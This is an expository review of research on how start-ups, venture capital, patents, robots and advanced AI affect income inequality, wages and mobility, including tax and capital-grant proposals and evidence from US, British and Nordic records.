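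The US accounts opened in July 2026. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money must go into funds that track US shares. Families and employers can add up to a combined $5,000 a year. If the funds earn 5% a year after inflation, a child with only the government's money will have about $2,400 at 18, while a child whose family also adds $5,000 on each birthday up to the 17th will have about $138,000. The accounts will make nearly all of these children shareholders, but private contributions could widen the gap in what they own.

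### Taxes and capital grants under advanced AI

Two 2026 papers work out what larger policies would have to do, though neither makes forecasts. Jackson and Kanik ask how heavily a government must tax the workers who build AI to compensate those whom AI replaces. The answer depends on the target. Restoring the replaced workers' old living standard takes a tax that rises and later falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows far faster than the shortfall. Preserving the replaced workers' share of national income takes a tax that keeps rising. With invented figures and equal numbers in both groups:

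| Stage | Replaced worker's pay | AI builder's pay | Tax to restore $50,000 | Tax to preserve the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $150,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Early | $40,000 | $170,000 | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Middle | $30,000 | $250,000 | 8.0% | 16.0% |
| Late | $25,000 | $600,000 | 4.2% | 21.9% |

Jackson and Kanik show that if one company controls AI, taxing its profits would not raise enough to pay for this at first, because those profits grow more slowly than the replaced workers' losses. A government would also have to tax AI's builders until profits caught up. The model cannot show whether high rates would discourage people from building AI, because everyone in it works the same amount whatever the tax.

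Growiec and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI can do every essential task. Software is then cheap to copy, but computers and robots are scarce, and their owners receive a growing share of income. Wage taxes would raise less and less revenue. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a stake in the hardware, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and rises with it.

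The arithmetic is simple in the extreme case where all income comes from capital. If a government taxes that income at a rate τ and pays the proceeds out equally, the Gini coefficient becomes

G after tax = (1 − τ) × G before tax

A 44% tax would lower a Gini of 0.75, the figure for US wealth, to 0.42, the present US figure for income before redistribution. This assumes that owners neither save less nor move their capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave people's preferences unspecified, so their framework cannot estimate either response.

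### Would founders still found firms, and stay?

In 2010 the United States temporarily exempted gains on certain small companies' shares from tax. Alexander Edwards and Maximilian Todtenhaupt (2020), in *Capital Gains Taxation and Funding for Start-ups*, found that qualifying firms raised about 12% more per funding round as a result. This supports the objection that taxing gains reduces funding for start-ups, although larger rounds do not necessarily mean more firms.

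Protection against failure can encourage people to start firms. France began letting unemployed people keep their benefits if their new business earned too little. Johan Hombert, Antoinette Schoar and colleagues (2020) found that the number of new firms rose by about 25%, and that the new firms performed no worse than earlier ones. Few of them were venture-backed, so the findings may apply more to shopkeepers than to software founders. They still suggest that spending tax revenue on insurance could offset some of the tax's discouraging effect.

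Taxes also drive some rich people away, but fewer than people often suggest in public debate. Katrine Jakobsen, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2024), in *Taxing Top Wealth*, used Danish and Swedish records to estimate that adding one percentage point to the top wealth tax rate reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. Moving between American states is easier than moving to another country. After California raised its top income tax rates in 2012, Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu (2024) found that high earners' responses cost the state about 45% of the expected extra revenue within the first year. Some of that loss came from people who left, but more came from those who stayed and reported less income. Founders can do this more easily than most, because they pay no tax on the growth in their shares' value until they sell.

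## Comparisons between cities and regions

Researchers cannot use national figures to separate the effects of software from those of offshoring and weaker unions, but comparisons between cities can help. The United States has several hundred metropolitan areas, and in any one year some receive billions of dollars of venture capital while others receive none. Because these areas share the same federal laws and recessions, researchers can check whether incomes changed more where start-ups got more money. Most of these studies measure pay or taxable income, so they leave out the wealth of founders who have not sold their shares.

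### Venture capital in 359 metropolitan areas

In the 1960s the Netherlands began to export large amounts of natural gas. The sales pushed up the value of the guilder, which made Dutch factory goods more expensive abroad, and the country's total exports fell. Economists call this Dutch disease. Kwon and Sorenson (2021), in *The Silicon Valley Syndrome*, asked whether a technology boom has a similar effect on a city. San Jose has no currency of its own, but a boom there raises rents and wages. A local furniture maker has to pay these higher costs while competing with furniture makers in cheaper places. A local bar pays them too, but its competitors are nearby and face the same costs, and its customers have more money to spend.

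A furniture maker belongs to the tradable sector, the industries that can sell outside their own region, unlike bars, dentists and other local services. Kwon and Sorenson also split the tradable sector into industries that attract venture capital, such as software, and those that don't. They followed 359 metropolitan areas from 2003 to 2012, using official records of establishments, jobs and average pay in more than 1,200 industries. An establishment is a single business location, so a new branch of a coffee chain counts as one. For each area and year, they added up the venture capital invested over the previous five years.

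Their main method uses fixed effects, which are separate adjustments for every industry, area and year. The adjustment for software removes its growth across the whole country, and the one for Boston removes any lasting difference in size between Boston's businesses and the average. The adjustment for 2009 removes the effect of the recession. The table shows the change predicted by a doubling of venture capital dollars after these adjustments.

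| Industries | Establishments | Jobs | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradable, funded by venture capital | +0.8% | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| Other tradable | −1.6% | −1.9% | no clear change |
| All local services | +1.3% | +1.3% | no clear change |
| Local services: lowest-paid quarter of industries | +1.8% | +1.1% | −2.0% |
| Local services: highest-paid quarter of industries | +1.2% | +2.1% | +1.8% |

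Job gains and losses in the tradable sector roughly cancel out, so most of an area's extra jobs are in local services. The lowest-paid quarter of service industries, which includes grocers and convenience stores, has more jobs than the other three quarters combined, so most new service jobs are low-paid. The funded industries pay about 60% more than the other tradable industries. An area therefore gains jobs at both ends of the pay scale and loses some in the middle.

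These percentages are small, but a doubling is also a small change in this market. Moving from the median area to one at the 90th percentile takes about five doublings, or 32 times as much money. Kwon and Sorenson calculate that, with that increase, pay in the best-paid service industries would rise by nearly 10%, and its ratio to pay in the worst-paid ones would rise from 2.3 to 2.9.

Venture capitalists may simply choose cities that are about to grow. To address this, Kwon and Sorenson also used an instrument, a variable that affects the amount of venture capital in a city but does not depend on the city's prospects. They multiplied each area's share of national venture capital in 1997–2002 by the national total in later years. An area with a 2% share would have predicted venture capital of $400 million when the national total is $20 billion and $600 million when it is $30 billion, regardless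 of local conditions in those years.

With the instrument, a doubling still adds 1.4% to jobs in the funded industries, but it no longer adds establishments or raises pay there. The other tradable industries lose 2.5% of their jobs, a worse result than without the instrument. Pay falls by 2.8% in the lowest-paid services and rises by 1.4% in the highest-paid.

Neither method deals fully with a city's long-standing mix of industries. Suppose a university town has had many software firms and few furniture factories since the 1980s. The adjustments account for the town's size and for national trends in software and furniture, but not for its lasting concentration in software. If the town also attracts a lot of venture capital, the estimated effect of that money will include part of the town's existing abundance of software firms and shortage of factories. The instrument has the same weakness,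 because it is based on which places already had technology firms around 2000. A separate adjustment for each industry within each area would solve this, though it would leave much less variation to study.

The estimates also depend on some very small sums. Kwon and Sorenson added one dollar to every total because zero has no logarithm. An area that goes from nothing to $1 million then counts as having had about 20 doublings, as many as one that goes from $1 million to $1 trillion. The effects have the same direction when they count funding rounds instead of dollars, but this is less reassuring about their size.

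### Whose pay fell?

Sorenson doubts that a 2% fall in average pay means that individual waiters and shop assistants took pay cuts. "I don't think that individuals are actually seeing their own wages decline," he says in UCLA Anderson Review's *Silicon Valley Syndrome*. He thinks the most employable people leave for better jobs, for example in technology firms, and that those who remain were already earning less.

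Suppose a café has five workers who earn $24,000, $24,000, $26,000, $26,000 and $40,000, an average of $28,000. The best-paid worker leaves for a $50,000 office job at a software firm, and the café replaces her with someone on $24,000. Average pay at the café falls by 11%, to $24,800, although nobody has taken a pay cut and the worker who left earns $10,000 more. Average pay per job also falls if more of the jobs are part-time, and the records that Kwon and Sorenson used do not show hours.

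Industry averages can understate pay gaps as well as exaggerate them. The best-paid quarter of local services includes hospitals, banks and law firms, and a hospital's average covers both surgeons and cleaners. If surgeons got all of the extra pay, the gap between them and the cleaners would be wider than the table suggests. Kwon and Sorenson did not calculate a Gini coefficient or a top income share for any city. They infer a rise in inequality from changes in pay and in the mix of jobs, which is reasonable but weaker than a direct measurement.

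### Low-paid residents after rent

Tom Kemeny and Taner Osman (2018), in *The wider impacts of high-technology employment*, adjusted the pay of local service workers in US cities for local living costs, since higher rent can leave workers worse off even if their pay has not changed. Where technology employment grew, these workers' real wages rose slightly, and the gains were similar across different kinds of service. On this evidence, growth in technology jobs has little effect on most service workers' living standards.

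In *Is There Trickle-Down from Tech?* (2016), Neil Lee and Andrés Rodríguez-Pose studied poverty in 295 US metropolitan areas between 2005 and 2011. Technology jobs raised the wages of workers without degrees and, less strongly, their employment. They had no real effect on poverty, especially extreme poverty. One likely reason is that many of the poorest households have nobody in work, so a tighter job market doesn't help them. The official US poverty line also doesn't account for local rents, so a city's poverty rate can stay the same while its poor residents have less left after paying for housing.

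Results for Britain are less favourable to low-skilled workers. Neil Lee and Stephen Clarke (2019), in *Do low-skilled workers gain from high-tech employment growth?*, studied local labour markets from 2009 to 2015. Every ten new high-technology jobs created about seven jobs in local services, six of which went to low-skilled workers. But low-skilled workers' average wage fell, and the fall was larger after housing costs. Wages rose for mid-skilled workers, but their employment did not.

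Part of the fall may again come from a change in which workers the average covers. If 100 low-skilled workers earn £18,000 each and six unemployed people then find work at £14,000, the average drops by 1.3% even though those six are much better off. Higher rent, by contrast, is a real loss for every tenant. UCLA Anderson Review also reports that William Yu, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found that low-skilled workers, even those in technology, lose buying power during technology booms because living costs rise.

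The American and British studies disagree partly because they group people differently. Kemeny and Osman grouped workers by industry, so their averages include dentists and accountants, while Lee and Clarke grouped them by skill. A boom could raise the average for local services without benefiting cleaners.

### Start-ups and the chance of moving up

Tax returns include profits and gains on sales once owners have received them, whereas pay records leave them out. Marinoni and John Voorheis linked all US individual income tax returns to a large Census Bureau survey to measure local income inequality and mobility. Their data on start-ups come from Jorge Guzman and Scott Stern, who estimate a firm's chance of growing very large from what is known when it registers, such as whether it has applied for a patent. On this kind of measure, 20 new firms that each have a 10% chance count for more than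 1,000 that each have a 0.1% chance.

In the revised version of their study, Marinoni and Voorheis find that start-ups raise local income inequality, but that the effect fades over time. Incomes rise across the whole distribution, with the gains concentrated among top earners. People who started out less well off also become more likely to reach the top. This effect is strong for Asian, Hispanic and foreign-born people, and less evident for Black people.

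The fading fits creative destruction, though inequality can still last if new founders keep replacing earlier ones. The result may be weaker for Black people because start-ups do less for them, or because too few Black residents live in places with many start-ups to estimate the effect well.

The finding on mobility is less certain than the one on inequality. In the first version, from 2019, almost all the gains went to the top 10% of earners, and Marinoni and Voorheis found little if any evidence that start-ups increased mobility. Both versions use tax and Census records, and inequality rises in both. The mobility result appears only in the revised version, so it probably depends on details of the data or method, and other researchers would need to reproduce it before readers could rely on it much.

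### Patents and the top 1%

Researchers can use patent records to separate the inventions of new firms from those of established ones. Aghion and colleagues used these records to compare US states from the 1970s to about 2010. They measured innovation by patents per person and by how often later patents cited them, since many patents are worth little. They tested whether a state's top 1% received a larger share of income two years after its innovation rose, adjusting for state and year.

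When innovation is one standard deviation higher, the top 1%'s share of income is about 4% larger, so a share of 15% becomes about 15.6%. The link is stronger higher up the income distribution, but even for the top 0.01%, a doubling of citations per person goes with only a 4.6% larger share. Innovation on this scale cannot explain the full rise in top income shares.

Aghion and colleagues found no significant link between innovation and the Gini coefficient, but innovation was associated with slightly less inequality among the bottom 99%. They suggest this is because a new invention lets the leading firm take the profits in a market that several firms had shared, so its owner joins the top 1% while the other owners, who had been doing fairly well, earn less.

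Not everyone in the top 1% who benefits is an inventor. Aghion and colleagues cite research on tax returns that found the top 1% income share rose by 11.2 percentage points between 1979 and 2005. Entrepreneurs, scientists and technical staff accounted for only 1.4 points of that rise. Financiers, lawyers and executives accounted for most of the rest, and some of them earn their money by serving innovative firms.

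To test whether innovation raises top incomes, Aghion and colleagues use membership of the Senate's Appropriations Committee, which decides how much federal money goes to research. A state with a senator on the committee tends to get more money for its universities, which leads to more patents a few years later. Seats often come free because a member dies or retires, and seniority strongly influences who fills them, so a state's membership has little to do with how innovative it already is. Alabama had a senator on the committee from 1995 to 2008, while California had none until the early 1990s. Innovation is still linked to top incomes when the researchers use only the changes in innovation that come from committee seats. But the committee also funds roads and military contracts, which could enrich a few business owners directly. Aghion and colleagues therefore adjust for highway and military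 spending, though they cannot adjust for everything a senator might obtain.

They counted a patent as an entrant's if the firm had first applied for one less than three years earlier. Patents by entrants and by established firms were both associated with higher top 1% shares, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. This is only moderate evidence against Jones and Kim's prediction that new firms lower top shares, because an old company that patents for the first time counts as an entrant and many start-ups never patent. The committee seats also change a state's total innovation, so they cannot be used to estimate what would happen if only new firms innovated more.

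Entrants and established firms differ more clearly in their links to mobility. Aghion and colleagues compared 569 local areas by the chance that a child from the poorest fifth of families had reached the richest fifth by about age 30. That chance was higher in areas with more patents, and they report that the link came mainly from entrants. The link was weaker in places whose industries spend heavily on lobbying, as their model predicts. This comparison covers only one point in time, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of states over time. Good schools, for example, could produce both inventors and upwardly mobile children.

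### Do rich residents bring start-ups?

A city may have many start-ups because it already has many rich people. Antonelli, Pialli and Tubiana (2026), in *The local spillover effects of top-income inequality on innovation*, argue that high earners save more, take more risks and prefer to invest close to home, so local firms find it easier to sell shares. Survey data support the first two claims. Among American households, 87% of the top tenth by income spend less than they earn, compared with 33% of the bottom fifth. The top tenth also hold 24% of their financial wealth in shares and bonds, compared with 3% for the bottom fifth.

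Antonelli and colleagues measured how unequal top pay was in each US metropolitan area in 2005–2007 and counted new establishments from 2006 to 2018. Within the same state, they found that areas with 1% more inequality in top pay had 0.7% more new establishments per person. The inequality measure covers full-time employees, not the self-employed, so profits that founders take directly from their firms do not drive the result. The link was strongest for new technology firms, and it was stronger in states with more venture capital deals.

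Antonelli and colleagues also used an instrument based on residents' ancestry. They reasoned that groups whose ancestors settled farther from Africa in prehistory are less diverse today, so incomes within those groups vary less. The instrument raises the estimate from 0.7% to 1.6%, but the higher figure is hard to trust because ancestry can influence business formation in many other ways. When they added measures of inherited cultural attitudes, the estimate fell to about 0.85%.

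A further test compares each city with itself over time, which removes the effect of its permanent characteristics. Without this step, a one-point rise in the share of income going to the top tenth is associated with 2.4% more new establishments. The figure falls to 0.1% when the step is included, or 0.4% with a different instrument. Most of the link between top incomes and new firms therefore reflects lasting differences between cities, such as universities or climate.

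The size of the reverse effect determines how far it distorts the other studies. Suppose 1% more start-ups raises inequality by a%, and 1% more inequality raises the number of start-ups by b%. A simple comparison of cities will then show a slope of

(a + bR) / (1 + b²R)

where R is how much inequality varies for other reasons, relative to how much start-ups do (both as variances). The table sets a at 0.10 and R at 0.1, which are invented values, and takes b from Antonelli and colleagues. The first two rows assume that the top tenth receives a third of income, and all four treat the two measures of inequality as equivalent.

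| Source of b | b | Slope a simple comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Same city over time | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Same city over time, with instrument | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Cities within a state | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Cities within a state, with ancestry instrument | 1.6 | 0.21 |

The estimates for cities over time imply that the reverse effect, of inequality on start-ups, hardly matters, while the ancestry instrument implies that a simple comparison would make start-ups look twice as harmful to equality as they are. The smaller figures are more believable because they rely on fewer assumptions about what makes cities different.

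The committee seats that Aghion and colleagues use protect best against this problem, since a state's rich residents do not cause a senator from another state to retire and free a seat. Kwon and Sorenson's instrument gives less protection because it depends on where venture capital went in 1997–2002, and the money may have gone to cities that already had many high earners.

Antonelli and colleagues find fewer new establishments where wealth is more concentrated, and they suggest that a rich elite may keep out competitors or resist spending on schools. High pay and concentrated wealth could therefore have opposite effects on new firms in the same city.

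### Industrial robots as a comparison

Automation can also arrive in places with few start-ups. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) covers such a case, the spread of industrial robots from 1990 to 2007 in 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. Robots spread quickly in some industries, especially car-making, and hardly at all in others, so a zone with many car workers in 1990 was much more exposed than one with many clothing workers. Because a local slump could also affect how many robots firms buy, Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in European industries to isolate the adoption driven by improvements in the technology.

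One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by about 0.4 percentage points and wages by about 0.8%, compared with less exposed zones. Blue-collar workers and those without a college degree lost the most. Exposed and unexposed zones had followed similar trends before 1990, which makes it less likely that car-making areas were already declining.

In the start-up studies, by contrast, most groups of workers gain jobs. Much of the difference comes from which places the researchers observed. Acemoglu and Restrepo looked at places that use the machines, while Kwon and Sorenson looked at places where new technology firms are based. Few robot makers had factories in the car towns, and the car companies' shareholders lived all over the country. If a San Francisco start-up sells software that replaces call-centre staff in Ohio, the first approach will show only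 the lost jobs in Ohio, and the second only the new jobs for engineers and waiters in San Francisco, so the two results are compatible.

### Gains and losses that cross city limits

A comparison between cities can measure only the difference between them. Suppose two cities have the same population, and a start-up in the first raises average income there by $500 a year. If the start-up takes customers from a firm in the second city and lowers average income there by $300, the comparison gives an effect of $800, although the average gain across both cities is $100. If residents of the second city instead gain $300 each from cheaper software and from their pension funds' shares in the start-up, the comparison gives $200, although the average gain is $400.

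Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between regions to try to correct for effects that spread from one region to another. Robots in one region make goods cheaper for buyers elsewhere. After allowing for that, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, about half of the local figures. The start-up studies make no such correction, though Kwon and Sorenson point out that later funding rounds often pay for spending outside the home region. Uber, for example, raised billions of dollars in the Bay Area and used most of it to subsidise drivers in dozens of other cities.

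The yearly adjustments remove the effects of recessions from the estimates, but they also remove the effects of anything else that changes incomes everywhere at once, such as a rise in share prices or software that every firm adopts in the same year. National inequality can also rise while inequality within each city stays the same, if the highly paid gather in a few cities and other employers move to cheaper ones. Kwon and Sorenson think a technology boom may well have this effect.

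*Entrepreneurship and Gentrification* (Gagliardi and Sorenson, 2025) looks at start-ups and who moves in and out of an area. It covers 633 London wards, which are small districts similar to neighbourhoods, and 6,419 start-ups founded between 2001 and 2016. When a ward had about eight more start-ups than usual over three years, its share of white-collar residents was later roughly 1.5 percentage points higher, and its shares of Black and less-educated residents were each about 0.7 points lower. Restaurants also became more expensive.

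House prices also grew faster after start-ups arrived, mostly in wards where many people rented, so landlords collected much of the gain. Gagliardi and Sorenson estimate that each start-up adds 1.2 percentage points to a ward's annual price growth, but this figure is doubtful. By their measure, prices in the average ward grew by 25% a year, yet they also report that London prices roughly quadrupled over 15 years, which is about 10% a year.

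Movement of this kind can change a neighbourhood's statistics without changing anyone's income. Suppose a ward has 50 households on £20,000 and 50 on £40,000. If ten of the poorer households leave and ten households on £80,000 arrive, average income rises from £30,000 to £36,000 and the gap between rich and poor widens. The ten that left may now pay less rent in a cheaper town or face a longer journey to work, but they no longer appear in the ward's figures. Gagliardi and Sorenson compared the censuses of 2001 and 2011, which record who lived in each ward at each date but not where the earlier residents went.

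Metropolitan areas are much larger than wards, so a family that moves across town stays in the data, but one that leaves the Bay Area for Nevada drops out. If low-paid workers are the most likely to leave, a study of the area's remaining residents will overstate how well low-paid workers did in the boom. Arrivals can push the figures the other way, since an engineer who moves in on $200,000 raises the area's top incomes but may have earned nearly as much in her last city. Only records that follow the same people wherever they live can separate the effects of migration from actual gains and losses.

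## Records of founders, employees and inventors

Denmark keeps a register that links every legal resident to an employer and to yearly earnings. Researchers can use it to follow a programmer who loses her job at a failed start-up and finds another in a different part of the country. Sweden and Finland have similar registers, and American researchers combine tax and Social Security records with data on venture capital deals. Most of these records measure wages well but have poor data on wealth, which is a particular problem for studying founders.

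### What founders receive

Founders of venture-backed firms usually accept a lower salary than they could earn elsewhere in return for a share of the money at exit, when the firm lists on the stock market or is acquired. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, studied these payouts in the United States over about 20 years. Founders received an average of $5.8 million at exit, but almost three-quarters received nothing, and a few received more than a billion dollars.

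Hall and Woodward then asked what such a gamble is worth to a cautious person. They set relative risk aversion, a standard measure of caution, at 2. At that value, the utility of wealth w is proportional to −1/w, so losing half her wealth would harm a founder as much as unlimited wealth would help her.

Take a founder whose savings and future pay are worth $1 million. She has a one-in-four chance of receiving $23.2 million and otherwise gets nothing, so her average payout is $5.8 million. The certain sum s that she should accept in exchange for the gamble, in millions of dollars, satisfies

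1/(1 + s) = 0.75/1 + 0.25/24.2

which gives $315,000. Real payouts are more uneven than this, and a founder also gives up salary to have a chance at them. Hall and Woodward calculate that, when the firm starts, the whole prospect is worth only slightly more than zero to her.

In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025) built on this work with data on about 96,000 start-ups and 180,000 founders from 1987 to 2021. They found that 84% of founders received nothing. In 74% of cases, none of the founders received anything because the firm failed or investors took all the proceeds of a poor sale. Even at firms that exited successfully, each founder had a 38% chance of having left beforehand with no payout. The 74% figure is close to Hall and Woodward's, so founders who left early probably account for most of the difference between the two studies.

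The top 2% took 80% of total payouts. Payouts in the upper tail follow a Pareto distribution like the one in Jones and Kim's model, with an η of about 0.97. At that value, the richest tenth of any top group gets more than nine-tenths of its money, compared with close to 40% for US wages in 2010. Azevedo and colleagues also report that the top 1% took 45%, which is too low to fit this distribution, so the exact shares are less certain than the finding that payouts are highly concentrated.

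Averaged over all founders, the payouts are worth about $460,000 a year after tax. Someone with a risk aversion of 1, half the value Hall and Woodward used, would take a pay cut of at most $60,000 a year for a chance at them. Many people who found such firms must therefore be unusually bold or confident, or rich enough to bear the loss.

Most business owners never raise venture capital. In *Entrepreneurship and income inequality*, Halvarsson, Korpi and Wennberg (2018) studied self-employed people in Sweden, both those who had formed a company and those who had not. They divided total income inequality among its sources and found that owners without a company widened the gaps at the bottom of the distribution, while owners with one widened them at the top. In their 2016 working paper, they described the effect at the top as only marginal, so the result for the bottom is firmer.

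A self-employed cleaner and the owner of a software company can therefore both add to inequality, for opposite reasons. But the method cannot show what either would have earned as an employee. If the cleaner would otherwise have had no job, her business may have narrowed the gap between her and everyone else.

### Gains that tax returns miss

A founder who has not sold her shares has no payout to record. Azevedo and colleagues found about 48,000 exits among their 96,000 companies, so roughly half of the firms had no recorded exit. Some unsold gains will never appear on a tax return. When an American owner dies, the law treats her heirs as having bought the shares at that day's price, so the earlier gain is never taxed as income. Azevedo and colleagues cite research that counts unsold gains as income and finds that the 400 richest American families pay a lower average tax rate than the population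 as a whole.

Some economists want governments to tax gains each year as they build up. Azevedo and colleagues simulated such a tax, with refunds for founders whose firms later lose value. At a tax rate of 20%, a founder whose stake rises from nothing to $10 million would sell a fifth of her shares to pay the $2 million tax. If the firm then failed, she would lose the other $8 million and receive a refund of $1.6 million, whereas under the present system she would have nothing. If the firm instead grew tenfold, her remaining shares would be worth $80 million, and she would keep $65.6 million after tax, compared with $80 million under the present system.

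In the simulation, founders own about 25% less of their firms at exit and the average payout falls by 15%, but the proportion of founders who receive something rises from 16% to 47%. Founders who mind risk only a little prefer the present tax, while more cautious founders prefer the new one. This result depends on the refunds, because even the cautious founders would be worse off if they could only set losses against future gains. A 2% yearly wealth tax would reduce founders' ownership by about as much but would give no refund when a firm's value falls. The main estimates assume that investors would offer founders the same terms as now, though investors might change them once the tax came in.

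### Pay at Danish start-ups

Employees also bear the risk that a start-up will close, but most own little of it. Burton, Dahl and Sorenson (2018), in *Do Start-Ups Pay Less?*, compared the pay of full-time staff at Danish firms from 1991 to 2006. Denmark suits the question because the state provides health insurance and pensions and very long working weeks are rare, so jobs differ mainly in pay.

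| Employees | Average yearly pay, firms 1–2 years old (kroner) | Average yearly pay, firms 9 or more years old (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 239,900 | 225,400 |
| 11–49 | 278,300 | 265,300 |
| 50–249 | 291,300 | 284,600 |

Larger firms pay more, and among firms of the same size, young ones pay slightly more than old ones. But young firms are nearly all tiny. Among firms aged one or two years, Denmark had about 88 with ten or fewer employees for every one with 50 to 249.

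These averages mix the effect of the firm with the effect of who works there. Older firms have more long-serving staff, and long service raises pay. Burton and colleagues therefore looked at new hires and matched people at small or young firms with similar people at large, established ones. After these adjustments, the smallest firms paid 10% to 15% less than the largest, and young firms paid more than old ones by less than 5%. The typical start-up pays less because it is small. ITIF (2018), a technology policy think tank in Washington, reports from the same study that only a quarter of start-ups paid new hires more than established firms did, but large start-ups paid 9% more.

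Results for other countries vary. *Does working at a start-up pay off?* (2021) cites some studies in which start-ups pay less than established firms and others in which start-ups, particularly the most successful ones, pay more. A Columbia Business School brief on research with US Census data describes a pay premium at young firms after adjustments for size and other differences. That agrees with the Danish result on age, though most start-up workers may still earn less than they could at a large company.

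A job that pays little at first could still lead to a better career. In *Do startup employees earn more in the long run?*, Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2019) cite research finding that founders who return to ordinary jobs earn more than similar people who never founded a firm. To see whether employees benefit in the same way, they followed Danes for ten years after a change of employer. They defined a start-up as a firm no more than four years old, and excluded anyone who owned part of the firm or had worked there from its first day.

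People who joined start-ups earned about 17% less over ten years than those who joined large, established firms. At the average Danish salary of about $42,000, that is roughly $7,000 a year. Nearly half of the gap arose because start-ups hired people who would have earned less anywhere. The rest depended on the start-up's size. People who joined a start-up with fewer than 50 employees earned 10% to 15% less than similar people elsewhere, while those who joined a larger one earned 2% to 4% more. The gaps lasted well beyond the first decade.

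Closures explain part of the loss. About half of Danish firms close within four years, or about 16% a year. If each closure cost an employee four months' pay, she would lose about 5% of her earnings in an average year, before any effect on her next wage. Sorenson and colleagues found that spells of unemployment also slowed later pay growth. Firm size also affects later pay, because employees who left small start-ups mostly went to other small firms and rarely to the large employers that pay more.

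The estimates may overstate the harm. Some people join a small start-up because nobody else will hire them, for reasons that a register does not record. The earnings measure also covers only wages, salaries and bonuses, so it leaves out the unemployment benefits that offset some of a Danish worker's lost pay. But if the results are roughly right, they weaken the claim that start-ups reduce inequality by creating jobs. As Burton and colleagues point out, a count of new jobs overstates the benefit if start-ups replace better-paid jobs at older firms with worse-paid ones.

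Denmark is a poor guide to places where staff receive shares. It has taxed share awards as ordinary income in the year a firm grants them, so few firms use them. Counting equity as labour income, as Eisfeldt and colleagues do, would change the Danish figures very little, but it could change the Bay Area figures a great deal. Even there, the shares would often be worthless, since firms that leave their founders with nothing are unlikely to leave much for staff.

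### How innovative firms divide their gains

Patrick Kline, Neviana Petkova and colleagues (2019), in *Who Profits from Patents?*, studied who gains inside a US firm when it wins a patent. They linked patent applications to tax records and compared firms whose application the patent office initially allowed with firms whose application it initially rejected. Both groups had an invention they wanted to protect, so this comparison is fairer than one with firms that never applied.

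Patents that looked valuable in advance raised output per worker and pay, while low-value patents had no detectable effect. On average, workers received about 30 cents of each extra dollar these patents generated. Pay rose about twice as much for people who had been at the firm since the year of the application, while starting pay for new hires did not change. The gains went mostly to staff who would be expensive to replace, so a cleaner may get nothing. A patent can therefore widen pay gaps within a firm as well as the gap between owners and staff.

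Finnish registers link inventors to their co-workers and to the owners of their firms. Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues (2018) used these registers in *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* to measure how the income gains from inventions between 1988 and 2012 were shared. Owners received a little over 44%, blue-collar workers about 26%, inventors 8% and other white-collar staff the remaining 22% or so.

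The blue-collar share is large in total but small per person, because many workers divide it. The table applies the Finnish percentages to a gain of €100,000 at a hypothetical firm.

| Group | People | Share of the gain | Gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 44% | €44,000 |
| Inventors | 2 | 8% | €4,000 |
| Other white-collar staff | 20 | 22% | €1,100 |
| Blue-collar workers | 50 | 26% | €520 |

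Some of the owner's gain makes up for losses, because Finnish owners had negative returns in the years before the application. But an owner who leaves profits in the firm, or keeps shares that have risen in value, is better off than her income suggests. Inventors gain more than their colleagues, but in both the Finnish data and this example, an inventor has to own the firm to get rich.

Low-paid workers seem to gain more in Finland than in the United States. Finnish unions negotiate pay for whole industries, which may spread gains more widely. The two studies also measure different things, because the Finnish one follows incomes around the date of an application and does not compare successful applicants with rejected ones.

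### When a rival innovates

A patent that helps one firm's workers may hurt workers at its competitors. In *Winners and Losers*, Green, Kogan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for about 780,000 workers at US listed companies between 1980 and 2020, using earnings records that continue after a worker changes employer. They valued each patent by how the firm's share price moved when the patent office granted it, and counted other listed firms in the same industry as competitors.

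| Five-year effect of innovation one standard deviation higher | At the worker's own firm | At rival firms |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Firm's employment | +2.9% | −2.7% |
| Existing workers' earnings growth, average | +0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Existing workers' earnings growth, top 5% of earners | +2.6 points | −4.0 points |
| Chance of losing the job involuntarily | −0.33 points | +0.81 points |

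A 10% rise in profits from a firm's own innovations raises its existing workers' earnings by about 1.4%, while a 10% fall in profits caused by rivals' innovations cuts their earnings by about 2.9%. Green and colleagues attribute the difference to who joins and who leaves. A growing firm spends part of its gains on new hires, but when a firm shrinks, its existing workers bear all the losses. The losses also last longer. Ten years later, workers' earnings were still 1.2% lower because of rivals' innovations, while the gain from their own firm's innovations had faded to 0.6%.

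A 1.4% pay rise for a 10% rise in profit is consistent with the 30 cents in the dollar that Kline and colleagues found. At a firm with $1 million of profit and a $3 million wage bill, profit would rise by $100,000 and pay by $42,000, so workers would get about 30% of the combined $142,000 increase.

Records of individuals matter because a firm's average pay barely changes when its rivals innovate. People who lose their jobs drop out of the firm's average but remain in the Social Security records. Green and colleagues had no information on why people left, so they counted a departure as involuntary if it came with an unusually bad change in earnings. This will have included some people who chose an easier job.

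When rivals innovate, the median worker's earnings growth falls by 0.8 points, but at the 5th percentile of earnings growth, which only one worker in twenty does worse than, it falls by 2.2 points. Among the highest earners, the falls are about 2 points at the median and 7.1 points at the 5th percentile. Green and colleagues think that highly paid people have skills that suit one particular product, so they lose more when it disappears. Part of the top earners' risk could also come from owning shares, because US wage records include income from many kinds of share award, and that income shrinks when a rival pushes down the share price.

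The estimates imply that if every firm in an industry innovated more by the same standard amount, the average existing worker would have a net loss of 0.4 points and the top 5% would have a net loss of 1.4 points. An innovation boom could therefore narrow pay gaps among the staff of established firms while enriching owners and new hires. That would fit Aghion and colleagues' finding that innovation goes with slightly less inequality among the bottom 99% in US states. But the sum of the two effects leaves out gains that everyone shares, such as cheaper goods, because the adjustments for each year remove them.

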